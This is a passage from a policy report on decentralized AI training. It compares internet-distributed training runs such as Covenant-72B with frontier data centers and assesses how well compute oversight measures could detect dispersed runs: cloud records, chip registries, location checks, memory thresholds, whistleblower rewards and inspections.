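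The actual gap in speed was much larger. By the earlier estimate of 7 × 10^16 operations per second for Covenant-72B, the data centers were over 4,000 times faster. A factor of two comes from Epoch AI's assumption that the data centers would train in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit.

By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It was about 370,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, and Epoch AI projected 1.1 million for July 2026 at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still ranks Colossus 2 first. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Amazon site in New Carlisle that Anthropic uses slightly ahead of it by electrical power. By comparison, Covenant-72B's 20 peers had about 360 H100-equivalents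 in total.

The compute used to train the newest models is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models has been limited since early 2025. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If Colossus 2's chips trained at 40% of their top speed, they could perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The best models of late 2026 may therefore have used several times as much compute as Grok 4.

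| Comparison | Internet training | Frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest runs, December 2025 | Up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | About 1,000 times |
| Covenant-72B and what Colossus 2 could do in 100 days | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | About 8,000 times |
| Speed, Epoch AI's figures | 9 × 10^17 per second | 3 × 10^20 per second | About 300 times |
| Speed, corrected for Covenant-72B | 7 × 10^16 per second | 3 × 10^20 per second | Over 4,000 times |
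| Chips, 2026 | 360 H100-equivalents | 1.1 million | About 3,000 times |

Later internet projects have not narrowed the gap. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but Macrocosmos trained it on only 1.1 billion tokens and stopped after about two days because of the cost. The run used 7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/700 of Covenant-72B's total. The blockchain company Gensyn reported capacity equivalent to more than 5,000 H100s when it launched in April 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz. But Gensyn runs a marketplace for separate computing jobs, so that figure is not the size of a training run.

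Even a small organization can do more with one cluster. In August 2026, Marin, an open research project with a staff of ten, began training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, gives the plan as about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP over three months on 11 Nvidia systems with 72 chips each. Those 792 chips would do more than five times as much computing as the Covenant-72B run.

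### Growth of 20 times a year against 5

Epoch AI also found that the compute used in the largest internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year, and a 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years (4^5 = 1,024). Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, which would fit a gap of about 2,000-fold.

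The result depends heavily on how fast internet runs grow. They would take ten years to catch up if they grew tenfold a year, and would never catch up if they grew fivefold a year.

Growth of 20 times a year was easy at first because the early runs were tiny, but it is now getting expensive. The chips for Covenant-72B cost roughly $2.7 million. At the same cost per operation, a run 20 times larger would cost $54 million, and one the size of Grok 4 would cost $2.8 billion.

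Growth also appears to have stalled in 2026. The largest run with published results is still Covenant-72B, which its developers announced in March. Growth of 20 times a year would have raised the record from at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP in December 2025 to about 10^25 a year later. One slow year could be a pause, which a single well-funded project could end.

Epoch AI used past volunteer and cryptocurrency networks to estimate that internet runs could get 50 to 5,000 times larger. It concluded that the fast growth could last three to six years. However, at 20 times a year, runs would reach those limits in 1.3 to 2.8 years. Growth of four times a year would take three to six years, so Epoch AI seems to have used the rate at which the gap closes instead of the rate at which internet runs grow.

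Growth in frontier compute may also slow. Companies have been training on more chips and for longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. It expects that runs may stop getting longer, which could slow growth after 2027. If frontier compute grew only threefold a year and compute for internet runs grew tenfold, the gap would close in about six years.

### Why capability lags less than compute

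A model trained with a thousandth of the compute trails by less in capability than in compute. Developers keep finding better designs, training recipes and data, so reaching a given capability takes less compute each year. More compute also does not guarantee a better model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

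Covenant-72B lags the frontier by more in compute than in capability. If frontier training compute grew fivefold a year up to Grok 4, it passed Covenant-72B's level in early 2021, five years before Covenant-72B appeared. But Clark compared Covenant-72B to models that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024, which makes the capability lag two or three years. That estimate is generous, because GPT-4, the best model of 2023, was well ahead of the open models that Covenant-72B resembles.

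A common estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. Some changes bring larger gains. The *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that Marin's switch to a mixture-of-experts design made training 6.7 times more efficient in theory than the project's earlier dense recipe, and 3.6 times more efficient on the chips it was using.

Small sites might not get the full benefit of such a change, because they lack the memory for large mixture-of-experts models. Frontier companies also keep many of their best methods secret. But Marin publishes its code, data and failed experiments, so anyone can copy what works.

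Better algorithms help an internet project a great deal in reaching a fixed capability, such as Grok 4's in 2025, but do little to help it catch up with the frontier, because frontier companies use them too. The table starts from Covenant-72B's compute and is based on the assumptions that frontier compute grows fivefold a year and that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by two-thirds a year.

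| Yearly growth of internet runs | Years to catch up with the frontier | Years to match Grok 4's capability |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 6.3 |
| 5 times | Never | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 10 | 2.0 |
| 20 times | 5 | 1.7 |

These times are optimistic because they ignore the quality lost by adding sites. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this loss multiplies the necessary compute by six at 10,000 sites, which would add about eight months to the 2.6 years in the second row. Still, an internet project that kept growing could reach the capability of a 2025 frontier model within several years, even if it never caught up with the frontier.

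### Why the world's chips are not an available pool

In principle, the world has more than enough AI chips for a training run the size of Grok 4. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Such a run would need about 150,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, less than 1% of the total. World capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI, so the total could reach about 50 million by the end of 2026.

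Most of these chips are already being used by their owners. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic probably more than a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together, the five best-equipped developers, which include the AI laboratories at Google and Meta, used less than half of the world's operating chips. Much of the rest is used to run open models, recommend posts and advertisements, generate images or do scientific work.

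Of the chips sold from 2022 to 2025, about 9 million H100-equivalents are available for anyone to rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. But rental chips are seldom idle for long when demand is high. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that rental prices had risen about 30% that year. Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. A dispersed project would have to outbid such customers and would need more chips than they do for the same result.

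The chips are also less concentrated than the record-breaking sites suggest. *Largest AI Data Center* compares the 5.2 million H100-equivalents operating at the sites Epoch AI tracks with the 20.2 million sold, so about three-quarters are elsewhere. Some are in smaller data centers, but a cloud company has no more reason to give away time there for dispersed training than in a large data center.

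How much compute a project could gather depends on who is behind it. The table compares four possible sources, with no deduction for slow links or lost quality.

| Source | Compute in 100 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, at Folding@home's peak | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 4% |
| A token-paid network with as much money as Bitcoin mining | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 6 times |
| One company's largest site (Colossus 2) | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 8 times |
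| A state with one site like Huawei's in Horinger | 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP | Just over half |

### Volunteers

Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulates how proteins move in order to help find drugs. At its peak in 2020 it performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Over 100 days that would be

2.43 × 10^18 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP,

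enough to train a model like GPT-4 or Llama 3.

Folding@home did not sustain that speed for 100 days. Protein simulation also suits volunteers' computers much better than training does, because each machine can work on its own part without waiting for the others. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) counts over two million devices at the peak, 1.4 million of them ordinary processors, and puts their combined speed at about half of Epoch AI's figure. Even by Epoch AI's higher figure, the average device was about 800 times slower than an H100. Few of the devices could have held even one stage of a large model.

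Modern gaming cards are much better. Pluralis-8B used about 100 machines at a time, 44 of which belonged to Pluralis, and performed 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP in 40 days. At the same output per machine, a run the size of Grok 4 would take about 670,000 machines running day and night for 100 days. That is fewer devices than Folding@home had, but each would need a card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory and a good connection. In tests by Avraham and colleagues, exchanges between machines failed more often at 50 and 100 Mbit/s than at 200. Over the 100 days, a card that draws 450 watts would also use about 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity at its owner's expense.

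People joined Folding@home in large numbers because they wanted to help find a treatment for COVID-19. Fewer people would probably volunteer to help train a general-purpose AI model, particularly when they can already use better models for free. Long, who founded Pluralis, also thinks unpaid contributions cannot match frontier companies.

Wealthy donors could contribute more chips than a crowd of volunteers. The chips for Marin's current run came from the family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Marin used them as a single cluster. Hall recalls that the team started an earlier model on chips the provider could take back at any time, and that its loss jumped repeatedly. The team changed the model's design and eventually moved the run to stable hardware.

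### Networks that pay in tokens

A network that pays its contributors can attract people who don't care about the model. Bitcoin is the main precedent. Its "miners" run machines that guess numbers, and the first miner to find a number that meets a set condition receives new coins. Long estimates that mining used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022. The 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts. Long concludes that a network with the right rewards can assemble 100 times more computing capacity than the largest company.

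The comparison looks much weaker in terms of money. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's mining machines and buildings at about $30 billion, based on one mining company's costs and the speed of the whole network. The same figures imply that the machines draw about 14 gigawatts, so a gigawatt of mining capacity costs about $2 billion. A gigawatt costs about $24 billion in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design for AI training. Bitcoin miners have therefore invested enough for roughly one gigawatt of AI computing, which is about the size of the largest AI data center in late 2026. Epoch AI calculates that such a site could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

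This investment would have to be repeated for AI, because Bitcoin's specialized chips cannot train models. Training is also much harder to organize than mining. Miners don't have to exchange gigabytes of data every few minutes, and anyone can check a winning guess instantly, whereas Covenant AI needed a complicated scoring system to judge whether contributors had helped.

Long proposes to pay contributors with a share of the finished model, in the form of credentials to use it. Contributors would receive these in proportion to their work and could sell them. The credentials would have value only if nobody could copy the model and offer it more cheaply elsewhere, so no participant may obtain all the parts. Pluralis-8B did not meet this condition.

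Other projects pay in a cryptocurrency whose price can fall quickly. In April 2026 Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, left the Bittensor network and sold about $10 million of its currency. According to BlockEden.xyz, Dare called the network's decentralization "theatre," and the currency lost between 20% and 28% of its value. Other participants restarted Covenant AI's projects from the public code, so the network survived without the team that had built its best model. But a similar price drop during a long training run would cut contributors' pay while their electricity and rental costs stayed the same.

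Splitting a model across cheap chips makes it easier to join a decentralized training network, but doesn't necessarily make training cheaper. A contributor could join Orion-100B with a single chip costing $1.25 an hour, while Covenant-72B required eight chips costing $50 an hour in total. A full copy of Orion-100B took 16 of the cheaper chips, at $20 an hour. Based on the two runs' reported speeds, each dollar bought about the same amount of training.

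Contributors who join for the money can leave if they can earn more elsewhere. An owner of a B200 server can rent it to an AI company at the market price, so a token network has to pay at least as much. The network has an advantage with chips that are hard to rent out, such as gaming cards or servers with slow connections, but these are also the hardest to train on.

### A company with many sites

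Large AI companies are already at the frontier and can pay for the chips. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. These companies' sites have enough memory, and each company can coordinate the work and trust all its machines. But they have no reason to use hundreds of small sites.

For *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Transformer interviewed Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can oversee computing power. They think only about a dozen companies own enough compute to train frontier models, even counting all of each company's sites.

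A smaller company could rent the chips. At the price implied by Covenant-72B's servers, about $2.80 an hour for each H100-equivalent, renting 150,000 for 100 days would cost around $1 billion. A few large clusters would make more sense than many small ones, because training with ten replicas loses far less quality than training with thousands. If slow links and extra replicas made the run six times less efficient, the bill would be $6 billion. A company with that much to spend could normally rent or build a single large cluster, unless the law prevented it or nobody had enough chips in one place.

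### A state

Unlike the others, a state can order companies to lend their chips, build fast links between cities and keep paying for years without a commercial return. It might also have a strong motive, for example if foreign export controls or a treaty prevented it from building a large AI data center openly.

China is the most likely candidate, because it has its own chip industry and limited access to Nvidia's best chips. Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Its computing capacity is about 7% of Colossus 2's. Two such sites could still complete a run the size of Grok 4 within 100 days at 40% of their chips' top speed. Since each site would be a large data center, the methods Google and Nvidia tested would suit them better than those for home computers.

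In December 2025 China opened a research network that may provide some of the necessary links, though it does not supply chips. It connects 40 cities with about 55,000 kilometers of optical fiber. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post from a data-center services company, repeats a claim that AI work spread over this network runs at 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. That is plausible for a few large sites with fast links, since Nvidia achieved 96% between two sites.

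Chip production is the tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies can make only in small quantities. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Dispersed training would let the government combine chips it already has in different places, but it would not supply more chips. A state without its own chip industry would have to buy or rent them.

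### The optimists and their interests

In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, Brukhman (2026) argues that a network of independent contributors is closing the gap faster than the United States or China, and that the winner of the AI race may not be a country. In comments reported by Live Bitcoin News, Brukhman said that the world has enough ordinary graphics chips to compete with large companies on frontier training, but that the algorithms are the obstacle. Epoch AI takes nearly the opposite view, expecting the algorithms to work and the chips to be scarce.

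The optimists have a reasonable case. Training runs over the internet grew faster than frontier runs until 2025, and improved methods now let people with a single graphics card take part. Bitcoin shows that strangers will build billions of dollars' worth of machines if a network pays them to. As Long points out, owners of large clusters could also join, so a decentralized training network is not limited to leftover chips.

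Most of the people who make this case would profit if others believed it. Brukhman runs CoinFund, a venture capital firm that specializes in blockchain companies. *Our Investment in Pluralis* (Brukhman, Braathen and Sharma) announced that CoinFund had backed Pluralis in 2024 and then co-led a further funding round. Brukhman told Fortune (2025) that if Pluralis succeeded, "this is going to change the world." Long is the founder of Pluralis, Macrocosmos develops its system on Bittensor, and BlockEden.xyz sells services to blockchain developers. Their test results may still be right, but their forecasts deserve more caution.

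Better algorithms have not brought much larger networks, which suggests that algorithms are not the main obstacle. INTELLECT-1 had 112 H100s at its peak in late 2024. Covenant-72B's method made each message 37 times smaller for a model of the same size, but its network had only about three times as much computing power. Over roughly the same period, the largest data center grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to more than a million. Pluralis-8B turned contributors away, which suggests that its software was also a limit. But it had the equivalent of only about 40 H100s, so even several times as many contributors would not have brought it near the frontier.

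## Would dispersed training defeat compute oversight?

Dispersed training mainly weakens oversight that depends on finding large buildings. It has much less effect on rules about who may buy chips or what developers must report. Researchers who disagree about how serious this is are often thinking of different offenders. A startup that splits a job among cloud accounts leaves records with its providers, while a state with its own data centers may leave none that outsiders can see.

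### Why researchers disagree

In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a late 2024 article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argued that compute thresholds would not last. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold soon covers small companies. But if lawmakers raise it, they miss capable models, because developers also learn to train them with less compute. Decentralized training makes this worse where a rule applies to each data center separately. If cloud providers have to identify only customers above a certain size, anyone who wants to avoid the check can keep each order below the size stated in the rule.

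Ball did not know whether training would work across sites with different owners or different types of chip. Covenant-72B has since been trained across sites with different owners, and Google has trained across sites with different types of chip, though both were far below frontier scale. The argument that dispersed training would defeat oversight is strongest against rules for single providers or clusters, and much weaker against thresholds for a whole training run, such as the EU's.

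Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer in 2025 that fears of dispersed training defeating oversight are overstated, because governments can track the purchases of the dozen or so frontier companies even if the chips are spread across many buildings. Transformer adds that a secret network of data centers would need a lot of new fiber-optic cable, and that laying it would be easy to spot.

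The point about cables applies to training that synchronizes at every step, as Nvidia's did between Chicago and Virginia, and much less to DiLoCo. The point about ownership is stronger, but it holds only at the frontier. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, and many more than a dozen organizations could get that many. A government worried about the most powerful models can watch a short list of companies, but one that wants to enforce a fixed limit has to watch more organizations every year.

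An international ban would need that kind of enforcement, including for small clusters that a developer could pool. Slow links between clusters would not deter a state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a government that wanted to break the agreement could easily afford to split a run, even if doing so made it 30% more expensive.

Kryś and colleagues expect dispersed training to make runs harder to detect and stop, but they think the amount of compute will still decide who leads, partly because large companies can adopt any method a volunteer network invents. They say governments may not need to restrict decentralized AI if it stays well behind the frontier and defenses against misuse improve in the meantime.

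Ansari is more concerned about timing, and warns that compute could become harder to detect physically within a decade. Chips that measure their own use would make up for some of that loss, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even if chip companies began now, the chips would not be widespread until sometime between mid-2032 and late 2034.

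The most detailed study of evasion is *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Rahman concludes from a computer model that training runs on unregistered small sites could pass existing compute thresholds, at costs that rise steeply with scale. This result is a good reason to close gaps in the rules, but it does not show that such a run would work, because the model extrapolates far beyond any run tested so far.

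### Who could stop a decentralized run?

Some researchers want governments to be able to halt the training or use of a dangerous model. Publishing a model already makes this harder, though Kryś and colleagues note that running a published model for many users still takes specialized chips. Most of these chips are in data centers, and a government can give orders to the data centers' owners. A full peer-to-peer network would have no such owner. Developers of decentralized AI know about this "no-off" problem but have no clear solution.

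No training run has reached that point. INTELLECT-2, Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B all depended on central servers, so a court could have interrupted them by ordering the operators to shut the servers down. The restart of Covenant AI's work from public code suggests that such an order might not have ended the projects for good.

Open networks are also easy to find, because they have to advertise for contributors, but governments would have difficulty holding people in many countries responsible. Most proposed countermeasures are meant to detect training runs, which is the difficulty when a single organization trains in secret. They would do little about a network that operates in public and ignores the law.

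Rahman rates six of them:

| Measure | Effect against non-state groups | Effect against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Cluster threshold that counts memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
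| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

These are one researcher's judgments, and Rahman recommends only the last four measures. The first two target internet connections that everyone else uses too. The table leaves out records kept by cloud companies, although they may be the easiest place to start.

### What cloud providers can see

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers. For billing and maintenance, these providers already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, how much power the chips draw, and how much data goes in and out. Ansari rates this kind of record-keeping as possible today on existing chips. Software can also use the records to guess whether a job is AI training. On one public dataset, the software was right 95% of the time across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers trying to hide what they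 do, and it becomes less accurate when a run is spread over several providers.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to recognize a divided run:

1. The provider compares each job with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as possible training.
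2. A program adds up the customer's jobs that ran one after another.
3. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. It then combines both kinds. If the total number of operations or the combined speed is too high, the customer is due for an inspection.

The limit on operations in the first step has to be far below the legal threshold, or the pieces of a divided run would escape notice. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24. Ten linked jobs of 2 × 10^25 operations each would then all count as possible training, and together they would total twice the threshold. Disguising a job does not help much, because a customer can add fake activity but cannot remove the computing that training requires.

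Low-communication training is the hardest case for this method. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold reduction in communication would leave a noticeable amount of traffic at frontier scale. The Covenant-72B run supports their argument, since a peer that took part in every round would have uploaded about 12 terabytes and downloaded roughly 200. Seferis and Fist also expect the regular timing of the exchanges to make a run detectable, but Kryś and colleagues think a developer could probably disguise the pattern. In their view, a run divided among several providers will be hard to detect unless the providers share information.

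Seferis and Fist say their method would fail if developers could train the parts of a large model almost independently and combine them at the end. Researchers have reported this for small models, but nobody has shown it for a frontier model. Reinforcement learning may come closer to this independence than pre-training does, although sites that generate attempts still have to download each new version of the model.

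Dispersed training also weakens the proposal's assumptions. The proposal assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, but smaller companies would have to join if small clusters became useful. It adds up jobs by customer, so identity checks must show when two customers have the same owner. Above all, it covers only rented chips. An organization that owns its chips leaves no cloud records, and a state can use domestic providers that do not report abroad.

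The burden would fall partly on ordinary customers. Seferis and Fist aim to make secret training take three years or more, not to make it impossible. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the limit on computing speed would then be about that of 100 H100s, and many companies rent that many for legitimate purposes. Inspectors would need a quick way to clear these companies.

US law has moved away from such checks. The 2023 executive order, which called on cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, is no longer in force. California's SB 1047 would have required checks on any customer who rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Providers could share records voluntarily. Seferis and Fist say this happens only in part, and they see politics as the main obstacle, because the United States, the EU and China would all have to cooperate.

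### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record who owns each chip and when it changes hands. It needs no new hardware, so it could include existing chips if their owners declared them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended a step in this direction, in which companies would notify the Commerce Department's export-control office whenever a controlled AI chip is exported or resold. The office could use its existing powers to do this. MIRI's draft treaty would go much further by having governments locate most of the world's AI chips at the start.

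MIRI expects that this would leave an evader with few chips. But even if governments found 99% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s would be missing, enough for a run the size of Grok 4. Most of the missing chips would probably belong to unrelated owners, and gathering them into one project would be difficult. Still, for the registry alone to rule out a large run, it would have to be nearly complete.

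Location checks would test whether a chip is at its registered location. In the leading proposal, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times its reply, which carries a cryptographic signature that only that chip can produce. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away by cable. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but the speed of light limits how close it can seem.

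Rahman argues that if most chips had this feature, the authorities could track down the sites of a dispersed run, and would also notice if many chips stopped replying. The second point is more convincing. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the method can show that a chip is in Malaysia and not in China, which is what export controls require, but does not reveal its exact location. The chips in a dispersed run inside one country may all be in permitted places. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes between checking where chips are, who uses them and what they are used for. Location checks cover only the first, so inspectors would need other evidence that two sites are working together.

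Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, which already contain the necessary secret key, but many older chips lack suitable firmware and would stay outside the system for years. Cost estimates vary, but they are tiny compared with the price of the chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says a software version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to Transformer, however, IAPS also estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

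*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and says the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It expects location checks to make smuggling more expensive and to generate leads, which it recommends following up with physical inspections. It also proposes that an independent organization run the servers, because chip companies have a conflict of interest.

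The chip industry has given mixed accounts of whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a member of Congress who co-sponsored a tracking bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed it could be done, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. In December 2025, it announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in.

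Other opponents worry less about whether tracking is feasible than about the harms it could cause. Hoefer argues in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking would create new security weaknesses and burden trusted companies, and prefers stricter vetting of customers and closer monitoring of cloud services. Foreign buyers might also turn to Huawei if they distrust American chips. The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund defends the tracking bill in *The Chip Security Act*, replying that, according to the bill's text, it does not require a kill switch or any mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area.

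The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. A House committee had approved a version in March, and by July its supporters were trying to attach it and two other measures to the annual defense bill. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval they needed before going into the bill, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), but Congress still had to pass the bill. One supporter put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65% (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*,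 2026).

Even if the act passes, it will do little about dispersed training. The committee's version covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism. It does not cover chips that stay in the United States or chips that China makes for itself. The department could also choose a mechanism other than location checks.

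Later chips might enforce limits themselves. Under offline licensing, a chip would stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a license. Another design would let a chip communicate at high speed only with an approved group of other chips. Rahman expects this to block DiLoCo's communication, but DiLoCo was designed for low-speed links, so the restriction would have to cover those as well. A third design, a built-in meter that counts operations, is best suited to overseeing dispersed training because it would work the same way in a small site as in a large data center. But Ansari found no working prototype that could withstand tampering by the chip's owner.

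### Counting memory as well as processing

Until 2026, every proposed or enacted cluster threshold measured size by processing speed alone, according to Rahman. MIRI's draft treaty now applies its limit of 16 H100s to memory as well, so an evader who stayed below it would have to train a smaller and weaker model or split the model among more sites.

MIRI says the change would force an evader to use five times as many sites and would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run. Rahman estimates a smaller cost increase, about 50%, for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Both figures come from simulation. A state could afford either increase, so the main benefit would be that the additional sites make the run easier to discover.

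The rule would apply to existing chips, and officials could calculate a cluster's memory from a list of its hardware. It would not help officials find clusters whose owners fail to declare them. Rahman expects little burden on others, because ordinary research workstations and standard eight-chip H100 servers are below the limit. More machines will exceed it as chips improve. Eight B200s are already as fast as about 18 H100s, so every participant in Covenant-72B would have had to register. No country has adopted the draft treaty.

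Kryś and colleagues make the related suggestion that export controls could focus more on the speed of a chip's memory and on the equipment that connects chips within a server, where DiLoCo does not reduce traffic.

### Purchases, staff and inspections

Every additional site gives investigators another chance to discover a training run. At each one, someone has to buy the chips, rent the space, arrange for power and an internet connection, install the servers and repair them. A small team can do all of this in a single secure data center, but using hundreds or thousands of sites makes many more people and suppliers aware of the activity.

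Suppose each worker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n workers reports it is

1 − 0.999^n,

which is about 5% for 50 workers and over 99% for 5,000. The real odds would be lower if the workers did not know what the servers were for or were afraid to speak. A project could get by with fewer workers if it rented its chips, but the cloud companies would then have records of it.

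Rahman proposes a whistleblower program to make people more likely to report unauthorized training runs. It would resemble the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. Rahman's program would work immediately with existing chips and cost other companies almost nothing. It would be much weaker against states, because foreign governments can punish informants whom an American agency cannot protect.

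The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a narrower program that rewards people who report violations of chip export rules and lets them do so anonymously. Rahman reported in May 2026 that the Senate had passed the bill. It would not cover a secret training run on legally bought chips.

Financial investigators could look for the chip purchases. Rahman estimates that a secret run under the draft treaty would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the scale of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, and several billion at 10^26 FLOP. Private companies in a market economy would find it hard to spend that much on chips unnoticed. Auditors could look for split chip orders much as banks look for split deposits. This approach would work whatever type of chip the buyer chooses. Investigators would need access to business records and a way to tell a suspicious buyer from the many companies that buy chips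 for ordinary reasons. A government that pays its own chipmakers leaves much less of a financial trail, although foreign intelligence services might still notice the supplies and construction. Extending anti-money-laundering methods to compute is so far only a proposal.

Inspections can provide proof that financial records and location checks cannot. An inspector who visits a site can count the chips, question the staff and look for links to other sites, so finding one site may expose the whole network. Rahman recommends visiting suspected sites at the same time, because training with newer methods can continue after losing some machines. The draft treaty would let the United States and China inspect sites at random or on suspicion. Nuclear arms control provides a precedent, as the United States and Russia inspected each other's facilities up to 18 times a year from 2011.

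Inspections work with any hardware but are intrusive, and a state has to agree to admit foreign inspectors. The Chip Security Act takes a weaker approach, listing periodic on-site audits as one mechanism the Commerce Department could require for exported chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Rehman (2026) argues that audits should instead be random or at very short notice, since a company that knows the date can move the evidence first.

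Power monitoring is less useful for finding small sites. Ansari says that electricity meters and infrared images can reveal large data centers but cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as nine households, so a site of that size would hardly stand out.

### The claimed benefits of decentralization

Strict oversight of small clusters would also restrict people with good reasons to use them. Ball points out that most universities have no more than a few hundred AI chips for all their researchers, and that pooling these chips would let academics train larger models. Startups could share machines or borrow spare capacity from data centers.

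A broader argument is that if a few companies own all the most capable models, people and countries that depend on them may lose economic and political influence. Kryś and colleagues describe cheap models with many owners as a possible remedy. Decentralized training has not yet provided that remedy. By mid-2025 the leading startups had raised about $145 million and hoped to train a model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of the year, but even Covenant-72B, which appeared in 2026, fell well short of that.

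Decentralized training would matter more if developers such as Alibaba stopped publishing their models. It would then be one of the few ways to get a capable model without a large company's permission. Supporters see this as the main benefit, and Kryś and colleagues also list it as a risk, because dangerous capabilities would spread the same way.

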